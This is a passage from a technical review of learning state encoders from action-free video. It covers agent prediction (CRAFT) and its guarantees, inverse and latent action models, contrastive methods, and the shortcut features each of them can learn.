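CRAFT can be used without specifying the starting state, as long as it is the same in every episode. Each state then has the same name in all episodes. If the names vary from episode to episode, the result is the distractor. Unaccounted-for variation in the starting state would therefore act as another mask. Suppose a share r of the episodes started in state 1 and the rest in the other state. The inferred states would be swapped throughout that share of episodes, so the true state bit would match only a share 1 − r of the labels. With r at 10%, it would still match the labels much better than the distractor does. In this environment the method should work until r reaches about 25%, where the classifier's two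 error shares add up to 0.5 and CRAFT starts to merge the two states. An owner could therefore still use CRAFT if the robots left from the same charging dock almost every morning, with a few exceptions.

### Why errors add up slowly

The predictor can also pick a close copy of the state, which sometimes reports a change that did not happen or misses one that did. After one such mistake, the inferred state stays wrong until a second mistake reverses it. If a share q of the changes is wrong at each step, and the mistakes at different steps are independent, then after n steps the share of wrong labels is

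(1 − (1 − 2q)^n) / 2

With q at 1%, this is 22% after 29 steps. The true state bit would then match 78% of the labels at step 30 and the distractor still only 50%, so the final encoder should tolerate a fairly large number of wrong labels. But if the predictor uses the same close copy at many steps in a row, the labels tend to follow that copy, and the final encoder may use it too. This may partly explain why CRAFT reached only 86.4% with 500 trajectories per agent.

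Repeating DRAFT, the two-step method, is risky because each new predictor can learn from the previous encoder's sorting errors. CRAFT trains all its predictors before sorting, so a wrongly sorted trajectory only adds a stray output to a group and doesn't change the outputs of the other trajectories.

Two further precautions make CRAFT robust to strays. It rounds the outputs to a grid, which in the test environment has 13 values from −1.5 to 1.5, so that the pairs from one transition mostly fall on one or two neighbouring values. It also ignores any value that too few trajectories share. The minimum rises from 0.065% of all trajectories at the first step to 1.9% at the last, because errors accumulate. The rarest real transition accounts for 15.6%, well above the minimum. Levine and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the number of misclassified trajectories grows only in proportion to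 the length of the episode.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee applies if the latent dynamics are deterministic, all episodes have the same starting state, and the agents' behaviour is independent of the exogenous factors. The true encoder must also be among the candidates. The remaining conditions set minimum values for three quantities, which CRAFT has to be given:

- ν, for coverage. At each step, every possible transition must occur in at least a share ν of all trajectories. In the test environment, ν is 5/32.
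- η, for balance. Each agent must contribute at least a share η of the examples of every transition. Here η is 1/5, because B makes the transition from 1 to 0 at step 2 only a quarter as often as A.
- α, for the difference in behaviour. For any state and any two states that can follow it, the agents' odds of moving to one over the other must differ by a factor of at least exp(α). Agent A stays or changes with odds of 1 to 1 and agent B with odds of 3 to 1, so the factor is 3 and α is ln 3.

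The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every encoder that CRAFT returns will be right on at least a share 1 − ε₀ of the observations of each latent state, up to renaming. For this, each possible transition must occur in the data a number of times of order

H² (ln(|Φ|/δ) + N²) / (ν η² α⁴) × max(1/ν², 1/(ε₀² ν′²))

with some logarithmic factors left out. H is the length of the episode, |Φ| the number of candidate encoders at each step, N the largest number of latent states at any step, and ν′ the smallest share of trajectories that are in any one state at a given step.

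If the other quantities stay fixed, doubling the episode length requires about four times as much data. In the test environment, the single-observation method needs about four times as much data for every additional step. The formula does not include the number of possible exogenous factors, and it includes the number of candidate encoders only inside a logarithm, so going from 128 candidates to a million would raise the requirement by only about 60%. A small difference between the agents greatly increases the data required, because halving α multiplies the requirement by 16.

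The paper's appendix gives the bound with its constants, the largest of which is 819,200. In the test environment, the bound requires about 8 × 10^15 examples of every transition to guarantee an encoder accuracy of 90% with 95% probability. (This calculation uses ν′ = 3/8 and, as the algorithm does, reduces α to 1 and η to about 0.18.) Since the rarest transition occurs in 5/32 of the trajectories, each agent would have to record about 3 × 10^16 trajectories. In the experiment, CRAFT reached 97.7% accuracy with 1,000 trajectories.

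Most of this excess comes from how few errors the proof allows. To keep the total error small at the end of the episode, it requires that at most one pair in 6,400 has an output away from its proper place on the grid. The data requirement grows with the square of 6,400, which contributes a factor of about 41 million. The proof must also cover errors arranged to do the most damage, whereas in the test environment the final encoder could probably still work with a fifth of the labels wrong. The theorem therefore shows how the data requirement grows, but it is no use for deciding how many videos to collect. Levine and colleagues say that the bound may not be the best possible.

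### How restrictive are the assumptions?

The theorem requires agents to ignore the exogenous factors but otherwise allows almost any behaviour. Agents may base their actions on all the latent states they have visited so far, and they may change their policies between episodes, for example to reach places that the recordings do not yet cover. Misra and colleagues allowed neither in their analysis of learning from video.

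Levine and colleagues defend assuming determinism and a fixed start by pointing out that Efroni and colleagues' algorithm needs nearly the same assumptions, even though it can act in the environment. Efroni and colleagues do allow rare random departures from determinism, far fewer than one per episode, and Levine and colleagues think they could adapt CRAFT's proof to this case. An algorithm by Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin handles random dynamics, but it must be able to return the environment to any observation it has already seen, which is impossible with only recorded videos. Several methods that use recorded actions don't need a fixed start, but they have no guarantee about how much data they need. Levine and colleagues suggest that a similar practical method may be possible for videos without actions.

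In the published version of their paper, Levine and colleagues note that the impossibility result for a single dataset holds even when the latent dynamics are fully deterministic, so the second agent is still needed.

The requirement that the agents differ in every state gets harder to meet as the number of states grows. If both robots turn left at a corner with the same probability, CRAFT can't separate the videos where the robot turned left there from those where it turned right, and the labels for everything that follows become unreliable. Levine and colleagues propose using several agents, so that at least one behaves differently at each state.

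More agents would also help when a state has many possible successors, a problem that doesn't arise in the test environment because each state there has only two. With two agents, the predictor outputs one number, so all the successors of a state must be spaced at least α apart on a single line. Ten successors with gaps of ln 3 would span 9 × ln 3, so the two agents' odds between the extreme successors would have to differ by a factor of 3^9 = 19,683. Smaller gaps would make the range more realistic, but the amount of data needed would rise steeply. A third agent would add a second number to the output, and successors that overlap in one number could differ in the other.

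Computation is another obstacle, because the theorem assumes that CRAFT can always find the candidate with the lowest loss. Levine and colleagues did this by trying all pairs of bits, but they acknowledge that optimising a model with rounded outputs may be difficult in practice. A neural network for camera images would face this difficulty.

### Recovering the actions instead

The method of Schur, which compares demonstrators to recover the missing actions, does not need deterministic dynamics or a common starting state. It assumes that the number of actions, k, is known, and expresses what each demonstrator's videos show as a mixture:

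P(x′ | x, d) = Σ_a P(x′ | x, a) × π_d(a | x)

The left side is the probability that observation x′ follows x in the videos of demonstrator d, which can be estimated from enough videos. The right side contains the two unknowns, the effect of each action a and the probability π_d(a | x) that the demonstrator chooses it. The effects don't depend on d, because the demonstrator's identity can affect x′ only through the action. Schur calls this the exclusion restriction.

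With one demonstrator, many combinations of action effects and action choices fit the data. Suppose a television has two channels and changes channel half the time, and the viewer presses two buttons equally often. One button could always change the channel and the other never, or one could change it 75% of the time and the other 25%. Both explanations predict a change rate of 50%.

Data from several demonstrators rules out some of the explanations, and Schur selects the remaining one whose action effects are least spread out. He writes each action's effect as a column of a matrix T and minimises det(TᵀT), the squared volume that the columns span. The aim is to attribute to the actions only what is needed to explain the differences between the demonstrators. He proves that this recovers the true effects and choices, up to renaming the actions, if the effects are linearly independent and the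 demonstrators are "sufficiently scattered".

The second condition requires exact zeros, as Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. For demonstrators, this means each action must have at least k − 1 people who never choose it in the given situation. This is considerably stricter than Schur's description, in which demonstrators give meaningfully different weights to the actions. With two actions, someone who never chooses one always chooses the other, so one viewer must always change the channel and another must never change it.

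Agents A and B do not meet this condition. If two viewers changed channel at their rates of 50% and 25%, using buttons that always work, the true effects would have a squared volume of 1. The videos would be explained equally well if the first viewer always pressed a button that works half the time and the second always pressed one that works a quarter of the time. This rival explanation has a squared volume of only 1/16, so Schur's criterion would select it. CRAFT can learn from these two agents because it assumes deterministic latent dynamics, which rules out unreliable buttons.

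With three or more actions, no demonstrator has to stick to a single action. Three actions can be drawn as the corners of a triangle, with each demonstrator as a point in it, closer to the actions they prefer. The condition roughly requires that a band stretched around all the points encloses the largest circle that fits in the triangle. Six demonstrators would be enough if each took one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and together they covered every such combination.

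Real videos also give only estimates of the probabilities. Barbarino and colleagues point out that the basic condition allows the points to only just enclose the circle, and then even tiny errors in the estimates can lead to a completely different solution. They prove that the solution stays close to the truth if the points enclose a somewhat larger region and the errors are small enough. Schur's guarantee assumes exact probabilities. He proposes a way to train neural networks on finite data, with penalties that favour a small volume and keep the learned demonstrators from becoming too similar, but he does not test it.

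### Settling the names

Schur's basic result applies to each observation separately, so the names of the actions might differ between observations. Action 1 could mean "left" in the lobby and "right" in the corridor. Schur rules this out by assuming that the observations form a connected space and that the effects of the actions change gradually between similar observations. Switching names would make those effects change abruptly, so the same names must apply everywhere. If the observations fall into separate regions, the names may differ between regions.

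A few labelled actions resolve the remaining ambiguity about which action is which. Four actions can be named in 24 ways, and the owner of the robots could find the right naming by recording her joystick commands during a short drive that uses each action. If there are separate regions, she needs some labels in each.

*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) shows that the learner does not need the demonstrators' identities if the environment has no randomness, because only the action can then make the same observation lead to different ones. The proof also requires that two actions never have the same effect, that each action occurs across a connected range of observations, and that the ranges of any two actions overlap. As in Schur's result, a small labelled dataset then links the learned actions to the real ones. This approach does not work on the robots' videos,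 at least in its exact form, because the next image depends on where pedestrians walk as well as on the robot's command.

The three approaches use different information to remove the ambiguity.

| | CRAFT | Schur | Lachapelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | An encoder for the latent state | Actions, their effects and each demonstrator's choices | Actions |
| Needs to know who made each video | Yes, two agents are enough | Yes, at least as many demonstrators as actions | No |
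| Randomness allowed | Only in the exogenous factors | In the effects of actions as well | None |
| Keeps names consistent through | The common starting state | Gradual change between similar observations | Gradual change and connected ranges |
| Tested on data | In the artificial environment | No | No |

CRAFT and Schur's method also fail differently when the demonstrators behave too similarly in some states. CRAFT follows each trajectory from the start, so a state in which both agents behave the same way can spoil the labels for all later steps. Schur's method treats each observation separately, and he shows that the actions remain identifiable at the other observations, with consistent names if those observations are still connected. But the owner with two robots can't use his method if the robots have more than two actions, because it needs at least as many demonstrators as actions.

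## Do other training objectives on one or two observations take similar shortcuts?

Agent prediction is one of several ways to train an encoder on one or two observations. Inverse models predict the action from two observations, latent action models compress the change between two frames, and contrastive methods classify whether two observations belong together. All three have shortcuts, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one can fail for another.

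### Inverse models

If the owner of the two robots had kept the joystick commands, she could train a program to predict each command from the images just before and after it. Passers-by don't help predict the commands if the drivers ignored them, so the encoder doesn't need to record them. But the encoder may also leave out part of the state.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, give a counterexample with six states in a cycle. In a version with rooms, a robot patrols six rooms arranged in a ring and numbered clockwise. Each command moves it one room clockwise or anticlockwise, or makes it wait. Suppose an encoder gives opposite rooms the same code, so that rooms 1 and 4 are X, 2 and 5 are Y, and 3 and 6 are Z. A clockwise move always changes X to Y, Y to Z or Z to X, an anticlockwise move does the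 reverse, and waiting changes nothing. Three codes are therefore enough to predict the command from two successive observations with 100% accuracy, as six would be, but a robot using them couldn't tell room 2 from room 5.

No amount of data can break this tie. A preference for small encoders helps leave out passers-by, but here it favors the wrong encoder. A learner that chooses the smallest of the equally accurate encoders would merge the rooms every time, whereas the paired method in the test environment picks the distractor at about half of the late steps.

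Lamb and colleagues therefore built an algorithm called AC-State on multistep prediction, a form of which Efroni and colleagues had already used. The program receives two observations k steps apart, together with k, and predicts the first action on the path between them. Suppose the robot starts in room 1 and takes two steps, with all commands equally likely. It can reach room 2 by moving clockwise and then waiting, or by waiting and then moving clockwise. It can reach room 5 only by moving anticlockwise twice. If the encoder separates rooms 2 and 5, the program can guess the first command correctly two thirds of the time across these three paths. If the encoder merges them, the three possible first commands are equally likely and the program is right only a third of the time, so merging opposite rooms now lowers its accuracy.

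Lamb and colleagues let k run up to the diameter D, the most steps that the shortest route between any two states can take. Their method, AC-State, can learn from one long recording, whereas Efroni and colleagues' algorithm has to return to a fixed start. AC-State recovered the states almost exactly for a robot arm, a maze with other agents and a simulated house.

### Where multistep prediction still fails

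*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) showed that AC-State can still merge states it should separate. The paper's first counterexample has ten possible observations, made from five latent states and a two-valued exogenous factor.

The five states could be a charging dock and four rooms. At the dock, the command "left" starts a loop through rooms B and C and back to the dock, and "right" starts one through D and E. In the rooms, either command moves the robot to the next place in its loop.

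The program can infer only commands given at the dock, because the others don't affect where the robot goes. It can infer those only from an observation one or two steps later, because after three steps the robot is back at the dock either way. The command was "left" if the later image shows B or C, and "right" if it shows D or E. Distinguishing B from C or D from E would not help the program infer the command. AC-State therefore returns three codes, for the dock, the left loop and the right loop.

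These codes are no good for planning. From the left-loop code, the robot's next step leads to the second room of the loop half the time and to the dock the other half. If the robot starts at the dock and receives the commands left, right, right, right, it passes through B, C and the dock and ends in D, but someone who had only the three codes could not predict this.

Levine and colleagues propose a fix called ACDF, which adds the task of predicting the next code from the current code and the action. This prediction is always certain with the true encoder, but with the merged encoder two next codes are equally likely whenever the robot is in the loops, which is two thirds of the time. The merged encoder's average loss on this task is therefore 2/3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.46 instead of zero, so ACDF selects the five-state encoder.

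ACDF needs multistep prediction as well as this second task. In the ring of six rooms, the three merged codes also follow consistent rules, so predicting the next code would not expose the error.

Levine and colleagues also found a problem with how far ahead the program has to look. Multistep prediction is sure to separate two states only if some third state can lead to either of them in exactly the same number of steps. They call the smallest such number the witness distance. B and C have none, because the robot is in B only 1, 4, 7 and so on steps after being at the dock, and in C only 2, 5, 8 and so on steps after. Environments with such a fixed cycle are called periodic, and AC-State can fail in them however far ahead it looks.

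Even a finite witness distance can be larger than the diameter. In a four-state example with a two-step loop and a three-step loop, the diameter is 3, but two of the states have a witness distance of 4, so AC-State with k up to 3 merges them. Levine and colleagues prove that a finite witness distance is at most 2D² + D, where D is the diameter, which gives 21 for a diameter of 3. They also construct environments in which the number of steps needed grows with the square of D.

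More data doesn't help in these cases, because the wrong encoder minimises the expected loss. Levine and colleagues also compared the two methods on images showing nine copies of a maze. The agent controls one copy, and other agents move at random in the rest. Both methods succeeded in all 20 training runs on the ordinary version, but on a periodic version AC-State succeeded in one run and ACDF in 19.

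They describe the failures as, in a sense, edge cases. If the agent can stay in even one state, AC-State should work with k up to the diameter. A robot that can wait at its dock should therefore avoid this problem, but an aircraft that has to keep moving might not.

### When the encoder sees too much

A single image often doesn't contain the whole state, such as how fast a robot is moving. Giving the encoder all the observations up to each step can supply the missing information, but it also creates another shortcut, as Wu, Evans and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs*.

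Suppose the program must predict the action at step 10 from the history up to step 10 and the history up to step 15. The longer history contains the observations at steps 10 and 11, so the encoder can infer the action from those two and carry it forward in memory. The multistep task then reduces to the one-step task and has the same failures. If the histories also include past actions, the longer one contains the action at step 10, so the program can reach 100% accuracy without encoding anything about the state.

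Wu and colleagues call this the "action recorder" problem. They solve it by hiding the steps between two stretches of observations. One encoder receives a short stretch that ends at step 10, and another receives one that begins at step 15. Only the first encoder is used after training, because a robot in operation has no access to future images.

These guarantees cover finite sets of states. Researchers still use one-step inverse models in continuous control without these guarantees. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses one and states that the multistep guarantees do not carry over to its setting.

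### Latent action models

A latent action model is trained without action labels. Its inverse part receives two successive frames, o and o′, and produces a short code z, the latent action. Its forward part receives o and z and reconstructs o′. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction and the real next frame. z is meant to describe what the agent did, because o already gives the forward part everything else it needs.

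But the next frame also contains changes that the agent did not cause. In the simplest case, the frame is a single number that changes by q because of the action and by ε because of exogenous factors:

o′ = o + q + ε

If z contains only q, the average squared reconstruction error is the variance of ε, but the error falls to zero if z contains q + ε. Reconstruction therefore rewards the model for putting the noise into z.

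In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear models in an Ex-BMDP, if exogenous changes affect every direction of the observation space, no model that minimises the expected loss has a latent action independent of the next exogenous state. They suppose that such a model exists, keep its forward part, and replace its latent action with one that copies as much of the next frame as the forward part can use. The new model has a strictly lower expected loss, so the original could not have been a minimiser.

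Limited capacity can also make the latent action z encode the noise instead of the robot's action. Suppose the robot's motion changes one feature of the image with variance 1, the lighting changes another with variance 4, and z can hold only one number. Recording the motion leaves an error of 4, while recording the lighting leaves an error of 1. Minimizing the error therefore makes z encode only the lighting.

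Latent action training favors encoding noise more strongly than agent prediction favors encoding the distractor. In agent prediction, the distractor can at best do as well as the true state, so whether the model learns it is partly luck. But a latent action that includes the noise does better on its training task than one that leaves it out, so training on more video of the same kind only reinforces the shortcut.

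### The swap test on robot video

Lee and colleagues looked for this leak in LAPA, an existing latent action model, using videos of robot arms from the Bridge V2 dataset. A companion dataset shows the same movements with a different, simulated robot body. The body serves as the exogenous state because it differs between the two versions while the movement stays the same.

In the test, the inverse part received the original current frame and the altered next frame, and the forward part received the same current frame and the resulting latent action. If the latent action described only the movement, the output should have shown the original robot after the move. Instead, the output resembled the altered robot.

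Lee and colleagues measured the match between images in decibels (dB), where a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. The output's match to the original next frame was 7.3 dB below the model's normal reconstruction of original video. Its match to the altered next frame was only 1.9 dB below the model's normal reconstruction of altered video. That reconstruction was 1.4 dB worse than for original video, so the altered images were only slightly harder for the model. The output was therefore 4 dB closer to the altered frame than to the original (7.3 − 1.9 − 1.4), and its squared error was about 2.5 times as large against the original as against the altered frame.

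The test's one weakness is that it used a kind of change absent from the training data, since a robot never changes bodies between two frames of a real video. The result shows that the latent action can carry the appearance of the next frame and that the forward part will use it, but it does not measure how much this happens in ordinary video.

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, used varied internet video to test what happens when a video suddenly cuts to another scene. A model could reproduce the new scene only by copying the next frame through the latent action, and none of the models they studied did so. The two results are compatible, because a whole new scene contains far more information than a new robot body, and Garrido and colleagues deliberately limited how much information the latent action could hold.

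Garrido and colleagues compared three ways of setting that limit. Sparse codes, with most entries near zero, and codes with added noise could both be adjusted over a wide range and captured events such as a man walking into the picture. Codes chosen from a fixed list, which many earlier models use, missed much of this detail. They wanted to capture the man, but the owner of the two robots would want to leave him out, and a limit on size can't separate wanted events from unwanted ones.

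### What removes the leak

Lee and colleagues analyse three remedies. The first is to train on features that change little when the exogenous state changes. They show that the average squared noise equals how often the exogenous state changes multiplied by how much the features change when it does. The environment fixes the first factor, but the choice of image encoder affects the second. DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, tends to respond more to objects than to background detail.

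The second remedy, cross-exogenous reconstruction, needs two versions of the same movement. The model infers the latent action from one version and uses it to reconstruct the next frame of the other. If the two versions were lit independently, encoding the lighting in the first doesn't help reconstruct the second, so only what they share is useful to encode. Two cameras filming the same arm could provide such pairs, but the latent action would still encode a passer-by visible to both cameras.

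The third is to make the latent action predict something that the exogenous state barely affects. Recorded actions are the clearest example. Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, is another option and needs no labels. It should work well against changes in lighting but less well in a busy corridor, because people walking past also produce optical flow.

Lee and colleagues trained LAPA's latent action model from scratch with each remedy. The table gives averages over five runs. The first results column shows the error in reading the arm's movement from the latent action, where always guessing the average movement would give an error of about 1. The second shows how much closer the swap test's output was to the altered frame than to the original, so a negative number means the model kept the original robot.

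| Training | Error in movement | Lead of the altered frame |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.42 | +0.7 dB |
| With cross-exogenous reconstruction | 0.36 | −3.2 dB |
| On DINOv2 features | 0.32 | −3.4 dB |
| With prediction of recorded actions | 0.12 | −4.0 dB |

All three remedies reversed the result of the swap test, but only the recorded actions made the latent action a good predictor of the movement. Stopping the leak is evidently not enough to make the model learn the action. In a simulated running task with shifting colours and camera angles, the remedies raised the resulting controller's score from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18, but the controller was still weak.

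Another option is to stop reconstructing images. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder to keep what it needs to predict rewards and its own next code, but this requires a reward signal. The owner of the robots has no rewards, recorded actions or matched pairs of videos. She does know which robot is in each video, and Schur's method uses that to recover actions.

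### Contrastive methods and the identity of the video

A contrastive method gives the program an observation and several candidates, one of which belongs with it. The others are called negatives. The program has to pick the right candidate by comparing codes, so the encoder learns whatever distinguishes it from the negatives.

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, studied what happens when the negatives come from other trajectories. They used 1,000 real 60-frame videos of a swinging pendulum. The program took two successive frames, predicted the code of the next two, and had to pick that code out from codes taken at the same moment in other videos. They then added random speckle to the images. One version had new speckle in every frame, and the other kept one pattern for the whole video, like dust on a lens.

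The fixed pattern is the same before and after but differs from video to video, so the program can use it to find the right candidate without knowing where the pendulum is.

Without added noise, or with new speckle in every frame, two-number codes formed a ring when plotted, and position on the ring matched the pendulum's angle. With fixed speckle, the ring broke up into clusters that each belonged to one video. In a separate test with eight-number codes, the error in reading the angle from the code rose towards that of random guessing as the speckle became stronger.

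Taking the negatives from other moments of the same video removes this shortcut. All the candidates then have the same speckle, so the speckle can't help distinguish them. The ring came back, and the error was close to that of a network trained directly on the true angles. Gulati and Nemenman describe the change in terms of mutual information. With negatives from other videos, training favours any information that two codes share at a given time, including which video they come from, whereas with negatives from the same video it favours only what they share once the video is known.

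### Do longer trajectories help?

Gulati and Nemenman varied the length of the trajectories in a second dataset, in which a dot moves at random around a small image. They also varied how long the noise persists, from a single frame to the whole video.

With negatives from other videos and strong noise, the worst error stayed near random guessing at every video length. A longer video provides more comparisons, but they can all be solved with the same fingerprint. Length does help if the noise lasts for a fixed number of frames and the video is longer than that, because the fingerprint then changes partway through.

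With negatives from the same video, the remaining errors were largest when the noise lasted about as long as the video. Such noise differs between distant frames but hardly changes between neighbouring ones, so the model can still use it to pick the right candidate. As the videos got longer, this peak shrank roughly as a power of their length. According to the paper's abstract, more trajectories do not fix the standard method either, but the reported experiments vary only the length.

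Taking negatives from the same video works only if each video covers enough of what the system can do. If a robot stays parked for an hour, its video has no different positions to compare. Repetition is also a problem, as Gulati and Nemenman note for periodic motion. If a robot passes through the lobby twice, training may push apart the codes of two images that show the same place.

### The same shortcut in puzzles

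Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found the shortcut without adding any noise in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025). They trained encoders on sequences of moves in five puzzles: Sokoban, Rubik's Cube, the 15-puzzle, Lights Out and Digit Jumper. They wanted the distance between two codes to reflect how many moves separate two positions, so that a solver could simply move towards the goal.

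In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze whose walls differ between games but never move during a game, so the walls identify the game. When the negatives came from other games, the program soon identified positions from the same game with almost 100% accuracy, but the distances between codes matched the real number of moves between positions poorly. The same happened in Digit Jumper, where the board is also fixed during each game.

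To remedy this, Ziarko and colleagues include each trajectory more than once in a training batch, usually twice, so that some negatives come from the same game. The distances then followed the real number of moves much more closely. Solving improved most in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two puzzles with a fixed background.

The method also helped where nothing stays fixed for the whole game. On Rubik's Cube, a solver that always moved to the neighbouring position closest to the goal needed 448.7 moves on average with this method and 1,830.3 with the standard contrastive method. On the 15-puzzle, it needed 82.4 and 119.5 moves respectively. Ziarko and colleagues suggest that a few moves leave much of a cube unchanged, so the unchanged parts temporarily identify which trajectory a position came from.

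Unlike Gulati and Nemenman, they got worse results when all the negatives came from the same trajectory. This may be because a pendulum video shows much of the pendulum's range, whereas a training sequence of 21 random turns visits almost none of the cube's 4.3 × 10^19 positions. The program probably needs comparisons between sequences as well to learn how those positions relate to one another.

### How far the parallel goes

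The speckle in the pendulum videos and the random bit in the constant-mask distractor are both set once per episode and then stay fixed. This kind of noise should be the least harmful to a latent action model, because its forward model already receives the noise in the current frame. Noise that changes between frames matters more.

Speckle is laid over the picture of the pendulum, while the mask is combined with the state by XOR. The effect of this difference on several training tasks can be calculated from the test environment's parameters. The table compares the true state, the distractor and a bit that shows only the mask, late in an episode. Every row except the first uses only episodes from agent B, which stays in its current state three quarters of the time. In the last two rows, the program chooses between two candidates by checking which one matches the current value, and guesses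 if both or neither match.

| Training task | True state | Distractor | Mask alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the agent from two successive values | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Guess the action, recorded as 0 or 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Guess the action, recorded as "stay" or "switch" | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pick the next value, with a negative from another episode | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Pick the next value, with a distant negative from the same episode | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

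The fourth row reproduces the pendulum failure, because the mask alone beats the true state. Taking the negative from the same episode reduces the mask to chance, as it did with the speckle. But the distractor has the same change bit as the state and ties with it in both rows, so choosing negatives this way can't separate the two.

Recorded actions separate them only if the labels record where the agent went. If the labels are "stay" or "switch", the distractor predicts the labels perfectly. Many joystick commands also describe changes. "Turn left" describes a change of heading, so an encoder that added a different fixed rotation to the heading in each drive would predict the command as well as one that used the true heading.

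There is also less evidence about the effect of more data than the resemblance suggests. Levine and colleagues varied the number of steps in simulations of their inverse models, and Gulati and Nemenman varied the length of the trajectories. Lee and colleagues and Ziarko and colleagues did not test different amounts of data, although the proposition about latent actions concerns expected loss and so applies to a learner with unlimited video. In these studies the shortcut persists with more data, but none reports an encoder that got worse as the data grew, as the paired method's did.

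## Does this happen with real behaviour and large datasets, and how can it be detected?

Similar shortcuts occur in telemetry from racing drivers, in robots trained on over a million episodes and in classifiers trained on millions of photographs. Most of these misleading features were not added deliberately, unlike the constant-mask distractor. Several studies found that the shortcuts persisted despite large amounts of data, but few report a learner that got worse as its dataset grew.

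### Recognising a policy by where it goes

A policy representation is a list of numbers that describes how an agent behaves. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues learned such representations in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (2018) by training on two tasks together. The first was to predict an agent's actions, and the second, a form of agent prediction, was to tell its episodes apart from those of other agents.

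Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, trained a model without the agents' names. Their recordings include actions, and they assume that a single policy controls each episode. The model turns recorded behaviour into a code of 64 numbers, then uses the code and the current state to predict the next action. After training the model, they used the agents' names to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the agent from the code.

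A code can identify an agent without capturing how the agent's actions depend on the state, because it may record only which states the agent visits or which actions it prefers. In Formula One telemetry, for example, the circuit was easier to identify from the codes than the driver was. Kang and Narasimhan detect such codes by testing the same agents on different states or with a different mix of actions. In one racing test, they train on other circuits and then try to identify the driver at Monaco. For chess, they hold out positions that several players reach, so that a player's favourite openings are less useful for identifying them.

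Their clearest result is for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the public recordings, controllers of different skill often visit different states, which makes them easy to tell apart. Kang and Narasimhan therefore generated larger datasets with harder splits. The table shows how often the probe identified the policy.

| Model | Original scale | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 100% | 76.3% |
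| Transformer with history | 100% | 100% | 61.8% |
| Diffusion model with history | 100% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Their method, which fits a code to each episode | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 20 times the scale, the autoencoder predicted actions better than the proposed method (median squared error 0.313 against 0.398), but its codes identified the policy less reliably. As in agent prediction, ranking the representations by their score on the training task gave the wrong order.

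The falling scores do not prove that more data hurts, because episodes also became longer and the tests became harder. The three baselines form their codes from only the last 16 steps, so longer episodes may have given the new method more to work with. Each model was also trained only twice. The diffusion model's 75%, with its reported spread of 0.354, means that one run scored 100% and the other 50%. On a different split at the same scale, the new method's lead over the autoencoder shrank to two points (74.4% against 72.4%). On that split, a classifier that looked for the most similar known code identified the policy at least 98.7% of the time for all four models, so the codes still contained the agent's identity in a form that the linear probe could not fully use.

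Results on human behaviour were mixed. With 21 drivers, the new method identified 19% correctly at Monaco, against 15.1% for the best baseline and 4.8% for chance. When the models learned from Monaco and had to recognise drivers elsewhere, all of them were within a percentage point of chance. On chess, the autoencoder did best, with 69.6% against 50.2%. The paper's tables contradict each other on recordings of people operating robot arms. The diffusion model is first at 100% in one table and last at 50% in another. Kang and Narasimhan reasonably conclude that their method helps most when agents can't be recognised by simpler habits.

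Whether visited states count as a shortcut depends on the purpose. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) argue in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* that states describe behaviour better than actions do. Two agents may choose almost the same actions, yet only one goes through a doorway. In a very random environment, different actions may make no difference to where two agents end up. Visited states are also useful evidence for the owner of the two robots, since DRAFT finds the true encoder because the robots visit the two wings at different rates.

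Visited states are less useful for telling agents A and B apart in the test environment. Over a 30-step episode, B spends only 1.7 percentage points more of its time in state 0 than A does. The agents differ in the order in which they visit states. The method that Kanervisto and colleagues adapted from speaker recognition ignores this order, so the two agents would look nearly identical under it.

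### Imitators that copy the wrong thing

Imitation learning trains a program to predict an expert's actions and then lets the program act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a common failure with a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions very well, but when the program drives, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied.

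Researchers reproduced the failure in several control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the observations of a program trained on the expert's demonstrations. Without the previous action, the program's performance approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations increased. With it, the program needed many more demonstrations to do as well in some tasks and never did as well in others. In Pong, the program given the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse.

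The same reversal occurred in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite. Giving the program the car's past path improved its prediction score from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but the distance it drove fell from 269 to 145 and its collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the case where the program infers the previous action from past observations. If a car waits at a red light for 300 frames and then drives off, a program that repeats the previous action is wrong only once in the recorded data, but it would wait at the light forever if it were driving the car.

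One study trained imitators on six simulated robots, showing them joint positions at two successive steps but not speeds. To check for copying, it measured how well nine past actions predicted the next one. In Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the imitator as for the expert, so the imitator was much more repetitive. Across the six tasks, greater repetitiveness was associated with lower reward.

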